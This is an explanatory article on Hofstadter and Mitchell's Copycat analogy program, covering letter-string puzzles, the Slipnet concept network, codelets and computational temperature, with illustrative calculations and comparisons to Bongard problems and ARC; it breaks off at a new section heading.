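# Fluid concepts and analogy-making in machine reasoning: Hofstadter's Copycat research and the systems that followed it

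## The claim that thinking is analogy-making, and the puzzles used to test it

Copycat is a computer program that solves small analogy puzzles made of letters. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote "Gödel, Escher, Bach", designed it in the early 1980s and built it with his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell. Several related programs came out of the same laboratory, the Fluid Analogies Research Group, and all of them explore the idea that human thinking consists largely of noticing that one situation is the same as another in the respect that matters. In this tradition, analogy-making means seeing two situations as the same at some level of description and carrying a role, a relation or a change from one to the other.

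In the simplest of Copycat's puzzles, known as letter-string problems, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must change *ijk* "in the same way". *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) reports that almost everyone answers *ijl*, which follows from the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor in the alphabet". But other rules fit the example just as exactly. "Replace the rightmost letter by *d*" gives *ijd*, "replace every *c* by *d*" gives *ijk* because the string contains no *c*, and "replace the whole string by *abd*" gives *abd*. The solver gets only one example, which cannot rule out any of these. People do sometimes give the odd answers, but even they tend to find *ijl* more convincing.

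A tempting explanation is that people pick the most abstract rule. The answer *ijd* clings to a particular letter, while *ijl* relies on a role ("rightmost") and a relation ("successor") that many other strings also contain. Hofstadter (1984), in *The Copycat Project*, the MIT memo that first set out the design, accepts that abstraction matters but denies that any fixed rule, however elaborate, could say which answer is best. His argument is a series of new targets for the same change, *abc* to *abd*:

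- With *aaabbbccc*, the natural answer is *aaabbbddd*. It changes a whole group of letters, although the example changed only one.
- With *abcd*, the abstract answer *abce* has a serious literal-minded rival in *abdd*, because the target contains *abc* itself.
- With *aababc*, most of the interest lies in where one cuts the string. Cut as *a-ab-abc*, it is a sequence of lengthening runs, and the satisfying answer becomes *aababcd*.
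- With *xyz*, the usual recipe breaks down, since *z* has no successor.

Agreement among people also drops quickly once the target stops resembling *abc*. Burns and Schreiner (1992), in *Analogy and Representation*, gave 140 psychology students two problems, with the targets *kji* and *mrrjjj*, and varied which came first. Of the 66 who saw *kji* first, 24 answered *kjh*, taking the predecessor because the string runs backwards, and 14 answered *kjj*, applying the usual rule unchanged. Of the 74 who had just solved *mrrjjj*, only 9 answered *kjh* and 43 answered *kjj*. Solving the other problem first changed what the students counted as "the same", which is a difficulty for any theory in which the right answer depends only on the strings.

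### The thesis

Hofstadter holds that people use the same judgement on *ijk* that they use all the time. In the 1984 memo he calls analogy the driving force behind cognition and expects reasoning, planning and language to grow out of it, whereas analogy is usually seen as one tool of a reasoning engine. The *FARG Research Overview*, from his laboratory at Indiana University, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, describes a continuum. At one end a person recognises the colour red, then a red apple on a table, then a mess on the back seat of a car. Further along, they recognise a mess in a friend's love life, and at the far end the irony of a surgeon dying of the disease she used to cure. On this view, each step involves linking the present situation to something already in memory, and people do this many times a second.

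Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) call this process high-level perception, and define it as making sense of complex data at an abstract, conceptual level. Low-level perception handles raw signals such as the pattern of light on the retina. Marshall's dissertation on Copycat's successor, *Metacat* (1999), gives an everyday example. Hungry at a picnic where the paper plates had run out, Marshall glanced at the frisbee in his hand and saw it as a plate. The situation led him to apply the concept "plate" to an object that normally calls up a different one, though he had not set out to compare frisbees with plates.

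For this to work, concepts cannot have rigid boundaries. Hofstadter and Mitchell illustrate this with a slightly harder puzzle. If *aabc* changes to *aabd*, what does *ijkk* change to? Applying the old rule literally gives *ijkl*, which strikes most people as crude because it breaks up the pair of *k*'s. Many prefer *ijll*, which replaces the concept "letter" with the nearby concept "group of letters". Hofstadter calls this a slippage. Some people remain dissatisfied because *ijll* ignores the doubled *a* in the original. If *aa* corresponds to *kk*, then the left end of one string matches the right end of the other, and *c* must correspond to *i*. Reading *ijkk* from right to left also reverses alphabetical order. So "rightmost" slips to "leftmost", "successor" slips to "predecessor", and the answer is *hjkk*.

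The same slippages applied to *ijk* would give *hjk*, an answer Hofstadter and Mitchell call bizarre. Nothing in that puzzle suggests reading the string backwards. Fluidity, in their sense, therefore means that concepts should slip under pressure from the situation and otherwise stay fixed. A program whose concepts never slip is easy to write, as is one whose concepts can always slip. Copycat aims for the behaviour in between, using a network of concepts and many small competing processes.

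The Center says that making an analogy means nothing more than recognising what something most centrally is. With a definition this broad, "analogy is the core of thought" is almost true by stipulation. Marshall plainly states the narrower, empirical part of the thesis, that the same mechanisms produce both ordinary recognition and rare creative leaps. This could be false, because people might identify an apple by one process and work out *hjkk* by a quite different one, slow and deliberate, and the two might have little in common beyond how we describe them. Letter strings can show that a proposed mechanism is capable of subtle analogies, but not, by themselves, that the same mechanism recognises apples.

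### Minds and machines

A claim about how people think needs different evidence from a recommendation to engineers. The Center says it is not doing artificial intelligence research. It builds programs to understand human minds, and its members are pleased when a program makes a clumsy mistake, since people make them too. But the ambition was wider from the start, and Hofstadter's memo presented the architecture as a general one, also suited to musical perception and scientific theorising. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) makes the engineering case directly. She blames the brittleness of the AI systems of the time at least partly on their inability to abstract and make analogies as people do, and argues that the field should work on these abilities.

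A program that makes the same mistakes as people, and has trouble with the same puzzles, supports the claim about minds even if its score is poor. A program that solves every puzzle by testing millions of candidate rules provides almost no evidence about minds, but it counts against the engineering claim, at least for puzzles of that kind, because it gets the answers without anything resembling human analogy-making.

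### Why letters

Hofstadter's group works in microdomains, which are deliberately tiny worlds for studying a general mental ability. Copycat's world contains the 26 letters in order, strings of them, a few small whole numbers, and relations such as sameness, successor and predecessor. The alphabet does not wrap around from *z* to *a*. Hofstadter and Mitchell left out the shapes and sounds of letters, any words the strings might spell, and arithmetic facts such as *t* coming eleven places after *i*. They also left out some human habits, such as knowing the alphabet better forwards than backwards.

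In Copycat, they meant "successor" to stand for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a run like *abc* to stand for any group linked by such a relation, such as a family or a workplace. They did not mean the program to be a theory of how people handle letters. They argue that sameness and one other relation are enough to build structures of any complexity.

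Hofstadter compares the letter-string domain to the physicist's ideal gas, which doesn't exist but has the main properties of real gases without the clutter. Marshall compares it to frictionless motion, which physicists had to understand before they could deal with friction. Chalmers and colleagues complain that much AI research of the period started from descriptions written by hand, so the programmer had already done the hard part, deciding what in a situation matters. In the letter-string domain, a program can start from the bare string and build the description itself. Hofstadter also observes that some answers appeal to people and others appal them even though nothing is at stake. He takes this as a sign that people are still using their ordinary judgement, which is easier to see with fewer distractions.

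Many readers have found this unconvincing because they think a toy world removes exactly the things that make thinking hard. Hofstadter replies that programs that appear to reason about heat flow or the solar system also work in tiny worlds, but their vocabulary hides this. The word "heat" in such a program is a label in a formal structure, and the program contains no other information about heat.

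Forbus, Gentner and colleagues defend a rival theory of analogy, but in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998) they accept part of this. They concede that some of their own examples have little content and that researchers can learn a great deal from a detailed model of a small domain. They add that Copycat's letters also have little content, since the program could never notice that *b* is a flipped *p*. By their count, Copycat describes its world with 26 predicates, while PHINEAS, a program that uses their matching method to learn physical theories by analogy, has 174.

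Their more serious worry comes from the "blocks world" of the 1970s, in which vision researchers worked on perfect line drawings of solid blocks. The researchers' programs depended so heavily on straight lines and clean corners that they often failed on anything else. A simplification helps only if one can later put back what it removed. Marshall acknowledges that Copycat does not learn new concepts or search a large memory for a situation worth comparing. He regards both abilities as complications to be added once the basics are clear, whereas Forbus and colleagues regard them as central to why analogy is interesting.

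The central objection to toy problems is that if concepts bend as they do because of how people acquire them, a hand-written network of concepts may imitate the bending but misrepresent its cause. Hofstadter's reply answers the weaker objection that small problems must be easy, since *aababc* is small but not easy. It does not establish that what works on letters will work in other domains. The group could find that out only by building programs for those domains, which it did for table settings, number sequences, typefaces and melodies, among others.

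### From Bongard problems to ARC

Before Hofstadter chose letters as his microdomain, he discussed the visual puzzles of Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, in "Gödel, Escher, Bach" (1979). A Bongard problem shows six small pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver has to state what all the pictures on the left have in common that those on the right lack. In problem 10, reproduced in Hodges's *Bongard Problems* (2026), the shapes on the left have roughly triangular outlines and those on the right roughly four-sided ones. The problem is hard because the outlines are only approximate, so a solver who insists on three straight edges will find hardly any triangles.

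Hofstadter sketched a program for these puzzles that already contained much of Copycat. It would describe each picture in simple terms, compare the descriptions, and let a concept that did not quite fit slip towards a related one. The 1984 memo traces Copycat's network of concepts back to that chapter.

Two smaller projects came between the sketch and the memo. Jumbo rearranges letters into plausible English-looking words without a dictionary, and Seek-Whence extends number sequences. The Center dates Copycat from 1983 to 1990. Hofstadter wrote the memo in January 1984, while visiting MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from Indiana, when the program was still under development. By 1988 he and Mitchell were at the University of Michigan, and their *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, published that year, includes complete runs of a working version. Mitchell finished her dissertation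 on Copycat in 1990 and published a book-length account in 1993. *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, which Hofstadter wrote with members of the group, collected the early programs in one volume in 1995.

Much of the later work on machine abstraction uses a third kind of puzzle. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and then a fresh input for which the solver must produce the output, cell by cell. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, in up to ten colours. Here is a miniature example, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

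```
   First pair            Second pair           Test

1 0 0     1 1 1       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 3  →  ?
0 0 0     0 0 0       0 2 0     2 2 2       0 0 0
```

The obvious rule is "spread the coloured cell along its row", which fills the middle row of the test grid with 3s. As with *ijk*, other rules also fit the examples. "Fill whichever outer row is nearest to the coloured cell" works for both pairs but gives no answer for the test, where the two outer rows are equally near. The rule the puzzle's author had in mind is the intended abstraction, and any other rule that fits is a shortcut. The corpus now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use grid pairs like these, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

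The three formats differ in what counts as a good result. An ARC puzzle has an official answer, and a solver must match every cell of it to score. A Bongard problem also has an official solution, but it is in words, so someone has to judge whether "three-cornered" is close enough to "triangular". A letter-string problem has no official answer, only the answers people give and how good they find them. A program that answers *ijd* has made no logical mistake, but its answer doesn't match what people prefer. A score on letter strings therefore measures agreement with people, and Burns and Schreiner's students showed that people do not always agree with one another.

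## The network of concepts: activation, depth and slippage

Copycat keeps its knowledge of the letter world in the Slipnet, a network of concepts that serves as its long-term memory. The Slipnet contains general concepts such as "successor", but no particular pair of letters in that relation. Particular letters belong to the Workspace, a short-term memory where small pieces of code called codelets build up a description of the current problem. The two memories influence each other throughout a run. Discovering an instance of a concept in the Workspace activates that concept in the Slipnet, and an active concept sends out codelets to look for more instances.

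The Slipnet has to let "successor" slip to "predecessor" in the *ijkk* puzzle but not in the *ijk* puzzle. It can do this because the distance between two concepts changes during the run, depending on what the program has found in the strings. A fixed table of similar concepts would give the same similarity in both puzzles.

### Nodes and links

Each concept has a node. Hofstadter and Mitchell put the total at roughly 60, and Marshall's diagram of the network comes to 59 once one fills in all the letters:

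| What the nodes stand for | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Letters | *a* to *z* |
| Lengths of groups | one to five |
| Positions in a string | leftmost, rightmost, middle, single, whole |
| Directions | left, right |
| Positions in the alphabet | first, last |
| Relations between neighbours | successor, predecessor, sameness |
| Groups built on those relations | successor group, predecessor group, sameness group |
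| Kinds of object | letter, group |
| Relations between concepts | opposite, identity |
| Categories | nine nodes, such as "direction", "length" and "string position" |

The length of a link between two nodes represents the conceptual distance between them. Some links join a concept to its category, such as "left" to "direction". Others join a concept to one it tends to evoke, so activation spreads from the letter *a* to "first" and from "group" to "length". A link can also have a label that names the relation between its two nodes. The link from *a* to *b* is labeled "successor", and the link between "successor" and "predecessor" is labeled "opposite".

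Each link label is itself a node with its own activation, which is how context can change the distances between concepts. In Marshall's diagram, five links labeled "opposite" join left to right, leftmost to rightmost, first to last, successor to predecessor, and successor group to predecessor group.

Each node in the network has an activation, from 0 to 100, that measures how relevant the concept currently seems, and a conceptual depth that never changes. Each link has a permanent intrinsic length and a current length, which can be shorter.

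### Conceptual depth

Conceptual depth is how abstract a concept is. Hofstadter and Mitchell describe it roughly as the concept's distance from what one can perceive directly. In the *ijkk* puzzle, anyone can see that the first string contains an *a*. It takes a little work to see that *c* is the successor of *b*, and some insight to see that one string is in a sense the opposite of the other. "Opposite" is therefore deeper than "successor", which is deeper than *a*.

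The designers ranked concepts this way because people tend to place the essence of a situation in aspects that are not on the surface. They gave high depths to concepts that they had seen recur across many kinds of situation and that had led to the best insights when they fitted. They set these depths in advance, and they acknowledge that a deep concept may turn out to be irrelevant to the problem at hand.

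Copycat's depth ranking compares concepts that describe different aspects of one puzzle, such as *a*, "successor" and "opposite". A ranking by generality, such as "poodle", "dog" and "animal", instead compares descriptions of one object. Dedre Gentner, one of the defenders of the rival theory of analogy, ranks concepts by logical form. She always treats a property of one thing as less abstract than a relation between two things, and that relation as less abstract than a relation between relations. Her ranking and Copycat's often agree, but Copycat gives the property "first in the alphabet" more depth than the relation "successor" because its designers consider the property harder to perceive.

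Depth mainly makes a concept lose activation slowly and resist slippage. Hofstadter and Mitchell sum up this resistance in the motto "Deep stuff doesn't slip in good analogies." If two situations share an essence and differ on the surface, a good analogy should give up surface features first. Using one number for both effects assumes that the concepts most worth remembering are also most worth leaving unchanged. This seems plausible as a rule of thumb, though a program could easily use two numbers. The preference for keeping deep concepts unchanged also has exceptions, since *hjkk* depends on a slip from "successor", which is not a shallow concept. Pressure from the situation must be able to override this preference.

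### One update

Activation changes in four ways, which are easiest to follow as the steps of a single update:

1. The Workspace sends activation to the concepts that codelets have just used. If a codelet links *i* and *j* as successors, "successor" gets a large jolt.
2. Each active node passes activation to its neighbours, and the nearer ones get more.
3. Each node loses part of its activation. Shallow nodes lose a larger share than deep ones.
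4. A node whose activation has passed a certain threshold may jump straight to 100.

Hofstadter and Mitchell describe a node's jump to full activation as probabilistic. Huang (2018), in *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project*, puts the threshold at 50 per cent and describes a node above it simply as fully active.

Hofstadter and Mitchell explain these steps in words and leave the exact formulas and constants to Mitchell's 1993 book. The formulas and numbers in the examples below are illustrative. They follow the verbal description, with round values that keep the arithmetic easy. A simple rule for the first three steps would be:

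new activation = old activation × (depth ÷ 100) + input from the Workspace + input from neighbours

Suppose "successor" has a depth of 50 and an activation of 40. It keeps half of that activation, or 20. If the Workspace adds 30 and neighbouring nodes add 6, the new activation is 56. This is above the threshold of 50, so the node has some chance of jumping to 100; otherwise it begins the next update at 56. Without the 30 from the Workspace, its activation would be 26, too low for a jump.

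The rule also shows what happens to concepts that receive no further input. Let the letter *a* have a depth of 10 and "opposite" a depth of 90, and start all three nodes at 100, leaving out the jump:

| Updates without input | *a* (depth 10) | "successor" (depth 50) | "opposite" (depth 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 72.9 |
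| 5 | 0.001 | 3.1 | 59.0 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.1 | 34.9 |

After three updates, *a* has almost no activation left, while "opposite" still has nearly three quarters of its activation. The jump to full activation can widen this gap. If the program tests every node above 50 at each update, *a* becomes ineligible after the first, while "opposite" remains eligible for six updates and could return to 100 at any of them with no new evidence.

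Abstract concepts need to stay active for longer because each codelet does very little. The discovery that activates "opposite" may come long before the discoveries that the concept should influence, and if it faded as fast as the letter *a*, it would have no effect on them. But a deep concept activated by mistake also takes a long time to fade.

### One concept through a whole run

*The Right Concept at the Right Time* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1990) includes snapshots of activations rising and falling during one run. The problem is to change *mrrjjj* in the same way that *abc* was changed to *abd*. The letters of *mrrjjj* do not follow one another in the alphabet, but its groups have lengths one, two and three, so a solver who thinks to count the letters in each group can find the same kind of sequence as in *abc*. Most problems of this sort have nothing to do with length, and the program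 starts the run with its node for length inactive.

At first "length" gets a little activation from "letter category", to which it is weakly connected, and then some more from "group", but the program is still unlikely to count anything. Then, 225 codelets into the run, it happens to record that *rr* has two letters, and "length" becomes fully active. Nothing else uses that fact, so the activation decays a good deal. Later the program tries the far-fetched idea that the single *m* is also a group, with a length of one. The lengths one and two now form a successor relation. "Length" stays active from then on, and "letter category" fades because codelets have stopped using it.

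The snapshots also include a false start. The letter *a* slightly activates "first", and "alphabetic position" then becomes highly active by chance. For a while the program is likely to describe letters by their place in the alphabet, but this proves unhelpful, and both nodes have faded by the next snapshot.

Mitchell and Hofstadter wanted to avoid two ways of searching through concepts that they consider psychologically implausible: treating every concept as equally available from the start, and ruling some out permanently. In the Slipnet, every concept has some chance of becoming relevant to any problem, though for most the chance is very small. One run shows the program dropping a concept and taking it up again after the evidence has changed, but a single run cannot show how often this works. Mitchell and Hofstadter expect "length" to fade for good with a target like *mrrrrjj*, where the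 lengths are one, four and two.

### How one slippage makes others easier

A codelet may propose that a part of one string corresponds to a part of another, a correspondence Hofstadter and Mitchell call a bridge. A bridge between two rightmost parts requires no slippage, but a bridge between a leftmost part and a rightmost part requires a slippage between the concepts "leftmost" and "rightmost". The program resists such slippages, but it resists least when the concepts are shallow and close together.

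Labels affect this because a link gets shorter as its label becomes more active. For an illustrative calculation, suppose that a fully active label cuts a link to 40 per cent of its intrinsic length, and a partly active one has a proportional effect:

current length = intrinsic length × (1 − 0.6 × label's activation ÷ 100)

chance of slippage = (1 − current length ÷ 100) × (1 − depth ÷ 100)

Let the link between "successor" and "predecessor" have an intrinsic length of 80, and let both concepts have a depth of 50.

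| Activation of "opposite" | Current length of the link | Chance of slippage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10% |
| 50 | 56 | 22% |
| 100 | 32 | 34% |

The chance more than triples without any change to "successor" itself. The same thing happens to every other pair under the label "opposite". Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote in 1988 that once an analogy includes one slippage between opposites, all pairs of opposites move closer together, and similar slippages become more likely. A shorter link also carries more activation, so an active "successor" now does more to activate "predecessor".

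In the *ijkk* puzzle, the first slippage is the hardest because "opposite" is still inactive. A bridge between *aa* and *kk* therefore needs a slippage across the full conceptual distance from "leftmost" to "rightmost". The program ignores how far apart *a* and *k* are in the alphabet, and the descriptions the two groups share can be enough to overcome the resistance to this slippage.

If they are, "opposite" receives activation and stays active because it is a deep concept. The links between "successor" and "predecessor" and between "left" and "right" then shrink. This makes it much easier to build a bridge from *c* at the right end to *i* at the left end, and to read *ijkk* as a backward sequence. Together these slippages give *hjkk*. With *ijk*, nothing starts this process, so the chance of the "successor" slippage stays at its resting level, 10 per cent in the example. The answer *hjk*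 is still possible, but it would take several unlikely steps in a row.

The 1988 paper includes a run with a similar plain target, *pqrs*. At one point the program considers mapping the *a* of *abc* to the final *s*, which would mean treating "leftmost" as "rightmost". The two concepts are close enough for the program to consider this mapping, but not close enough in that context for it to compete with the straightforward mapping from *a* to *p*, and the program soon drops it.

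Labels remove the need for a separate rule for each slippage that tends to accompany another, and the number of such rules would grow quickly with the number of concepts. The program needs only the information that left and right are opposites, as are successor and predecessor. The designers assume that a person who has reversed one thing becomes readier to reverse others. This fits the *hjkk* example well, but the program's success on that puzzle would not by itself confirm the assumption.

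### A concept as a region

Mitchell and Hofstadter say that a concept such as driving has no fixed boundary. They illustrate this with a host whose friend fails to turn up for dinner. At first the host thinks of traffic or trouble with parking, but two hours later the host is ringing the hospital. The host always associated driving with accidents, but only weakly, so the possibility came to mind only after a long wait.

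In the Slipnet, a node is only the centre of a concept. The concept also includes the nodes around it, each to a degree that depends on its current distance from the centre. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this surrounding region a halo, and compare the centre to a city's official limits and the halo to its much vaguer metropolitan area. One node can lie in several halos at once. In the illustrative calculation, "predecessor" is 80 away from "successor" when "opposite" is inactive and 32 away when it is fully active, so activating "opposite" broadens the concept of "successor" without changing its central node.

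Hofstadter and Mitchell insisted that a concept needs a centre, because a slippage is a jump from one concept to another and needs a definite start and end. They also used this requirement to distinguish the Slipnet from the neural networks of the time. Networks with a single unit for each concept had centres but no halos, while networks that spread each concept over many units had diffuse regions with no explicit centre. Hofstadter and Mitchell concluded that neither kind had a counterpart to slippage.

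The argument depends on what one counts as a centre. They concede that a name attached to a diffuse region would serve as well, and that concepts in the brain probably have no explicit centre at the level of neurons. Their model is set at a higher level, where they think it is realistic to speak of centres. The argument therefore supports using centres in a model at that level, but it does not rule out that a network without explicit centres could behave as if it had them.

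### What the designers fix and what a run can change

The designers chose the nodes, the links and their labels, the depths and the intrinsic lengths. During a run, only the activations and the current lengths change. When the input stops, activations decay and the links relax to their intrinsic lengths. Hofstadter and Mitchell therefore call the network elastic, and contrast it with a neural network in training, whose weights have no normal state to return to.

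Every run begins from the same state, in which the concepts for describing single letters, such as "letter category" and "string position", are active, while "opposite" and "length" are not. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this state neutral, but they point out that it contains preferences. For example, concepts already differ in depth, and the program tends to find a group of identical letters sooner than a run of successors of the same length.

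The Slipnet cannot reproduce the order effect that Burns and Schreiner found, because Copycat keeps nothing from one run to the next. Copycat would approach *kji* in the same way whether or not it had just solved *mrrjjj*. The Slipnet models how concepts change within one problem, but people seem to carry some of that change over to the next.

The hand-made network is small. In fargonauts' *Copycat*, a public Python version that descends from the original through a Java translation, the Slipnet's file takes up 248 of the program's 4,981 lines. The network's numbers are harder to tune than to write down, and Mitchell later described the program's architecture and parameter tuning as complicated and "somewhat ad hoc". In a discussion recorded in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), she suggested that automatic program-writing methods might help a system learn such a network. *ARCANA*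 (2026) replaces the Slipnet with a language model's prior knowledge.

Copycat also cannot add a node or a link during a run, so pressure can only change how likely the existing possibilities are. Hofstadter and Mitchell's 1988 list of interesting targets includes *ace*, in which each letter comes two places after the one before. A person soon thinks of "successor of the successor" and may answer *acg*, but none of Copycat's 59 nodes stands for that relation.

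## Codelets, random search and temperature

Codelets do all of Copycat's work on the letter strings, and each one does very little. Hofstadter and Mitchell say that it hardly matters whether any particular codelet runs, because only the combined effect of many of them counts. No central routine decides what happens next. The waiting codelets sit in a pool called the Coderack, and each has an urgency, a number that sets its chance of running next. A run repeats these steps until the program has an answer:

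1. Draw one codelet from the Coderack at random, favouring high urgencies, and remove it.
2. Run it. It may examine part of the Workspace, build a structure there or destroy one.
3. If it found something promising, let it post follow-up codelets, with urgencies that reflect how promising the find was.
4. Top up the Coderack with general-purpose codelets, and let active concepts post codelets of their own.
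5. At intervals, update the Slipnet and recalculate the temperature, which measures how incoherent the current description is.

### What codelets build

At the start, the Workspace contains little more than the letters. The program knows each letter's type, which letters are neighbours, and which ones stand at the ends of their strings. Codelets can add five kinds of structure:

- A description attaches a concept to one object, such as "middle" to the *b* in *abc*.
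- A bond joins two neighbours in the same string, such as the two *r*'s in *mrrjjj*.
- A group combines neighbours that have the same kind of bond between them. Groups can contain other groups, so *ijkk* can become a successor group made of *i*, *j* and the pair *kk*.
- A bridge joins an object in one string to its counterpart in another.
- A rule describes how the first string changed. Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989), explain that the program fills in the template "Replace … by …" and expects exactly one letter to have changed.

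Each structure takes several codelets to build. In *mrrjjj*, one codelet finds two neighbouring *r*s and proposes a sameness bond between them. It then posts a second codelet to estimate how strong the bond would be, given the bonds already in place and the concepts now active. If the estimate is high enough, the second codelet posts a third, which tries to build the bond. Huang calls the three a scout, a strength-tester and a builder. Once the bond exists, other scouts can propose *rr* as a group on the basis of that bond, and the proposal goes through the same stages.

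A builder codelet may find that its proposed structure conflicts with an existing one. For example, the string *abc* can be a successor group read from left to right or a predecessor group read from right to left, but the Workspace never holds both readings at once. The program chooses between conflicting structures at random, with odds that depend on their strengths. A structure is stronger when it involves deeper concepts and when it fits better with its neighbours. In one run that Mitchell and Hofstadter recorded, codelets proposed a right-to-left predecessor bond between *b* and *c* when the program had already grouped *abc* from left to right. The existing group was much stronger and survived.

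Codelets also choose which objects to examine, and they favour salient ones. An object is more salient if it has many descriptions that use active concepts, and also if it has few connections to other objects, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call unhappiness. Unhappiness draws codelets towards letters that the current description leaves out.

### Codelets with and without a target

Bottom-up codelets look for any similarity or relation, and their urgency is the same in every problem. An active concept triggers top-down codelets that look for its instances, and the more active the concept, the higher their urgency.

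At the start of a run, the Coderack contains only bottom-up codelets. Once these have found a few bonds, top-down codelets appear and gradually come to dominate. An active successor concept can make the program search harder for successors, but it cannot create them in a string that has none.

Hofstadter and Mitchell call each such tendency a pressure. A pressure to see successors consists of the urgencies of many codelets, the activation of "successor" and the strengths of the bonds already built. The program doesn't store pressures separately, and one codelet may advance several at once. No part of the program plans the run, though someone watching may see a steady drive towards a goal.

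### Why the draw is random

Under the basic rule in Hofstadter's 1984 memo, a codelet's chance of running next is its urgency divided by the sum of all the urgencies on the Coderack. Suppose the Coderack holds 90 codelets of urgency 1 and one of urgency 10. The urgencies add up to 100, so the most urgent codelet has only a 10 per cent chance of running next, whereas a program that ran tasks in order of priority would choose it at once.

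Hofstadter and Mitchell defend the random draw of codelets as a fair way to divide effort. They compare a "grass-roots" pressure, made up of many low-urgency codelets, with an "elite" pressure, made up of a few high-urgency ones. Always running the most urgent codelet would let a small elite pressure block any number of grass-roots ones.

They also deny that the randomness comes only from running the program on a serial computer. On parallel hardware, each codelet would need its own processor, running at a speed set by its urgency. Without a common clock, the order in which the processors changed the shared Workspace would still be unpredictable.

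These arguments make a good case for giving each pressure a share of the effort, but a weaker one for doing so by chance. A scheduler could hand out turns in a fixed rotation, with more turns for urgent work, as time-sharing computers can. The random draw also means that the program can reach different answers to the same problem on different runs. The designers can then compare how often the program gives each answer with how often people do.

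### Jumbo, enzymes and Hearsay II

Hofstadter first worked out this scheme in Jumbo, his anagram program, which he developed mostly in 1982. Jumbo combines letters into clusters, clusters into syllables, and syllables into a candidate word. It has no dictionary, so it judges a candidate by how well the parts fit together.

The living cell partly inspired Copycat's design. Enzymes drift through a cell until they meet molecules that fit them, which they then join, rearrange or break up. One enzyme's product becomes another's raw material, and long chains of these reactions build complex molecules without anything in the cell directing them. Codelets act like enzymes, and the mix of codelets changes with what they have built, much as a cell's mix of enzymes does. The cell shows that organised work doesn't need a director, but not that human thought is organised in the same way.

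The other model was Hearsay II, a speech-understanding system from Carnegie Mellon University. Its modules wrote hypotheses about sounds and words on a shared "blackboard", and each module ran only after passing preliminary tests. Hofstadter kept the shared memory and staged tests in Jumbo but made two important changes. Jumbo chooses its actions by lottery, whereas Hearsay II tried to schedule each one intelligently. Hearsay II also kept rival interpretations of the same stretch of sound side by side, and three interpretations for each of five stretches give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Jumbo and Copycat avoid this growth by keeping only one interpretation at a time. Hofstadter also doubts that people can hold several interpretations in mind at once.

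A program that keeps only one interpretation can easily get stuck. Jumbo might build the syllables "poo" and "eep", which are fine by themselves but make a poor word in either order. Codelets that only join things could never recover from this, so Jumbo also has codelets that regroup, turning "pan-gloss" into "pang-loss", and "breakers" that take structures apart. If one piece is clearly the problem, the program can send a breaker to it. The fault is often harder to locate, and Hofstadter introduced temperature for these cases.

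### Temperature

In Copycat, the temperature goes from 0 to 100. It falls as codelets build more structures and as those structures get stronger and fit together better. It rises when good structures break. The temperature controls how random the program's choices are, including which codelet runs, which object a codelet examines and which competing structure wins. Mitchell and Hofstadter reason that the program should not rely much on early urgencies and strengths, because they are based on little information. Later estimates are better grounded, so the program should follow them more closely.

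Hofstadter and Mitchell describe the effect for an object A that is twice as salient as an object B. At a middling temperature, a codelet is twice as likely to choose A. At a very high temperature, A has hardly any advantage, and at a very low one, its advantage is much greater than two to one. Here is an illustrative formula that behaves this way, with *T* for the temperature:

weight = urgency^((100 − *T*) ÷ *T*)

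chance = weight ÷ sum of all the weights

At a temperature of 50, the exponent is 1 and the chances are proportional to the urgencies. At 100, the exponent is 0 and every codelet has the same chance. As the temperature approaches 0, the exponent grows without limit and the most urgent codelet almost always runs. Suppose four codelets are waiting while the program works on *ijkk*:

| Codelet's task | Urgency | Chance at *T* = 80 | Chance at *T* = 50 | Chance at *T* = 20 |
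|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a sameness bond between the two *k*'s | 40 | 29% | 40% | 72% |
| Look for more successor bonds | 30 | 27% | 30% | 23% |
| Look for any relation between neighbours | 20 | 24% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Test a bridge from the left end to the right end | 10 | 20% | 10% | 0.3% |

At a temperature of 20, the exponent is 4, so urgencies in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1 become weights in the ratio 256 : 81 : 16 : 1. The unlikely bridge, which has the lowest urgency, gets one turn in five at high temperature and about one in 350 at low temperature.

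This fits poorly with Hofstadter and Mitchell's insistence that codelets should run in exact proportion to their urgencies. Under the formula above, they do so only at a temperature of 50. In the example with 90 codelets of urgency 1, the codelet of urgency 10 has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen at that temperature but a 99 per cent chance at 20. Late in a run, Copycat therefore behaves much like the priority-driven systems its designers criticise. They want it to become more deterministic as it learns more, so their argument for proportional selection applies mainly to the earlier part of a run.

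Mitchell compares this change with the psychologist Anne Treisman's account of perception, which moves from a broad, parallel stage before attention to a focused, serial one. The resemblance is suggestive, but many mechanisms could produce such a shift.

Mitchell and Hofstadter's recorded run shows how the temperature responds to the program's progress and failures. The problem was to change *xyz* as *abc* had changed to *abd*. The temperature started at 100, dropped to 76 and then 71 as bonds and bridges appeared, and came close to 0 once the program had matched the two strings letter by letter. The program then tried to replace *z* with its successor, which doesn't exist. This failure sent the temperature back to 100, and structures began to break. The temperature had fallen to 60 by the time the program began to read *xyz* backwards from *z*.

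The temperature was almost at its minimum just before the rule failed. Temperature measures how well the structures fit together, and a coherent description can still fail to produce an answer. The same limitation applies to the final temperature, which Hofstadter and Mitchell later used as a rough measure of how good an answer was by the program's own standards.

### How this differs from simulated annealing

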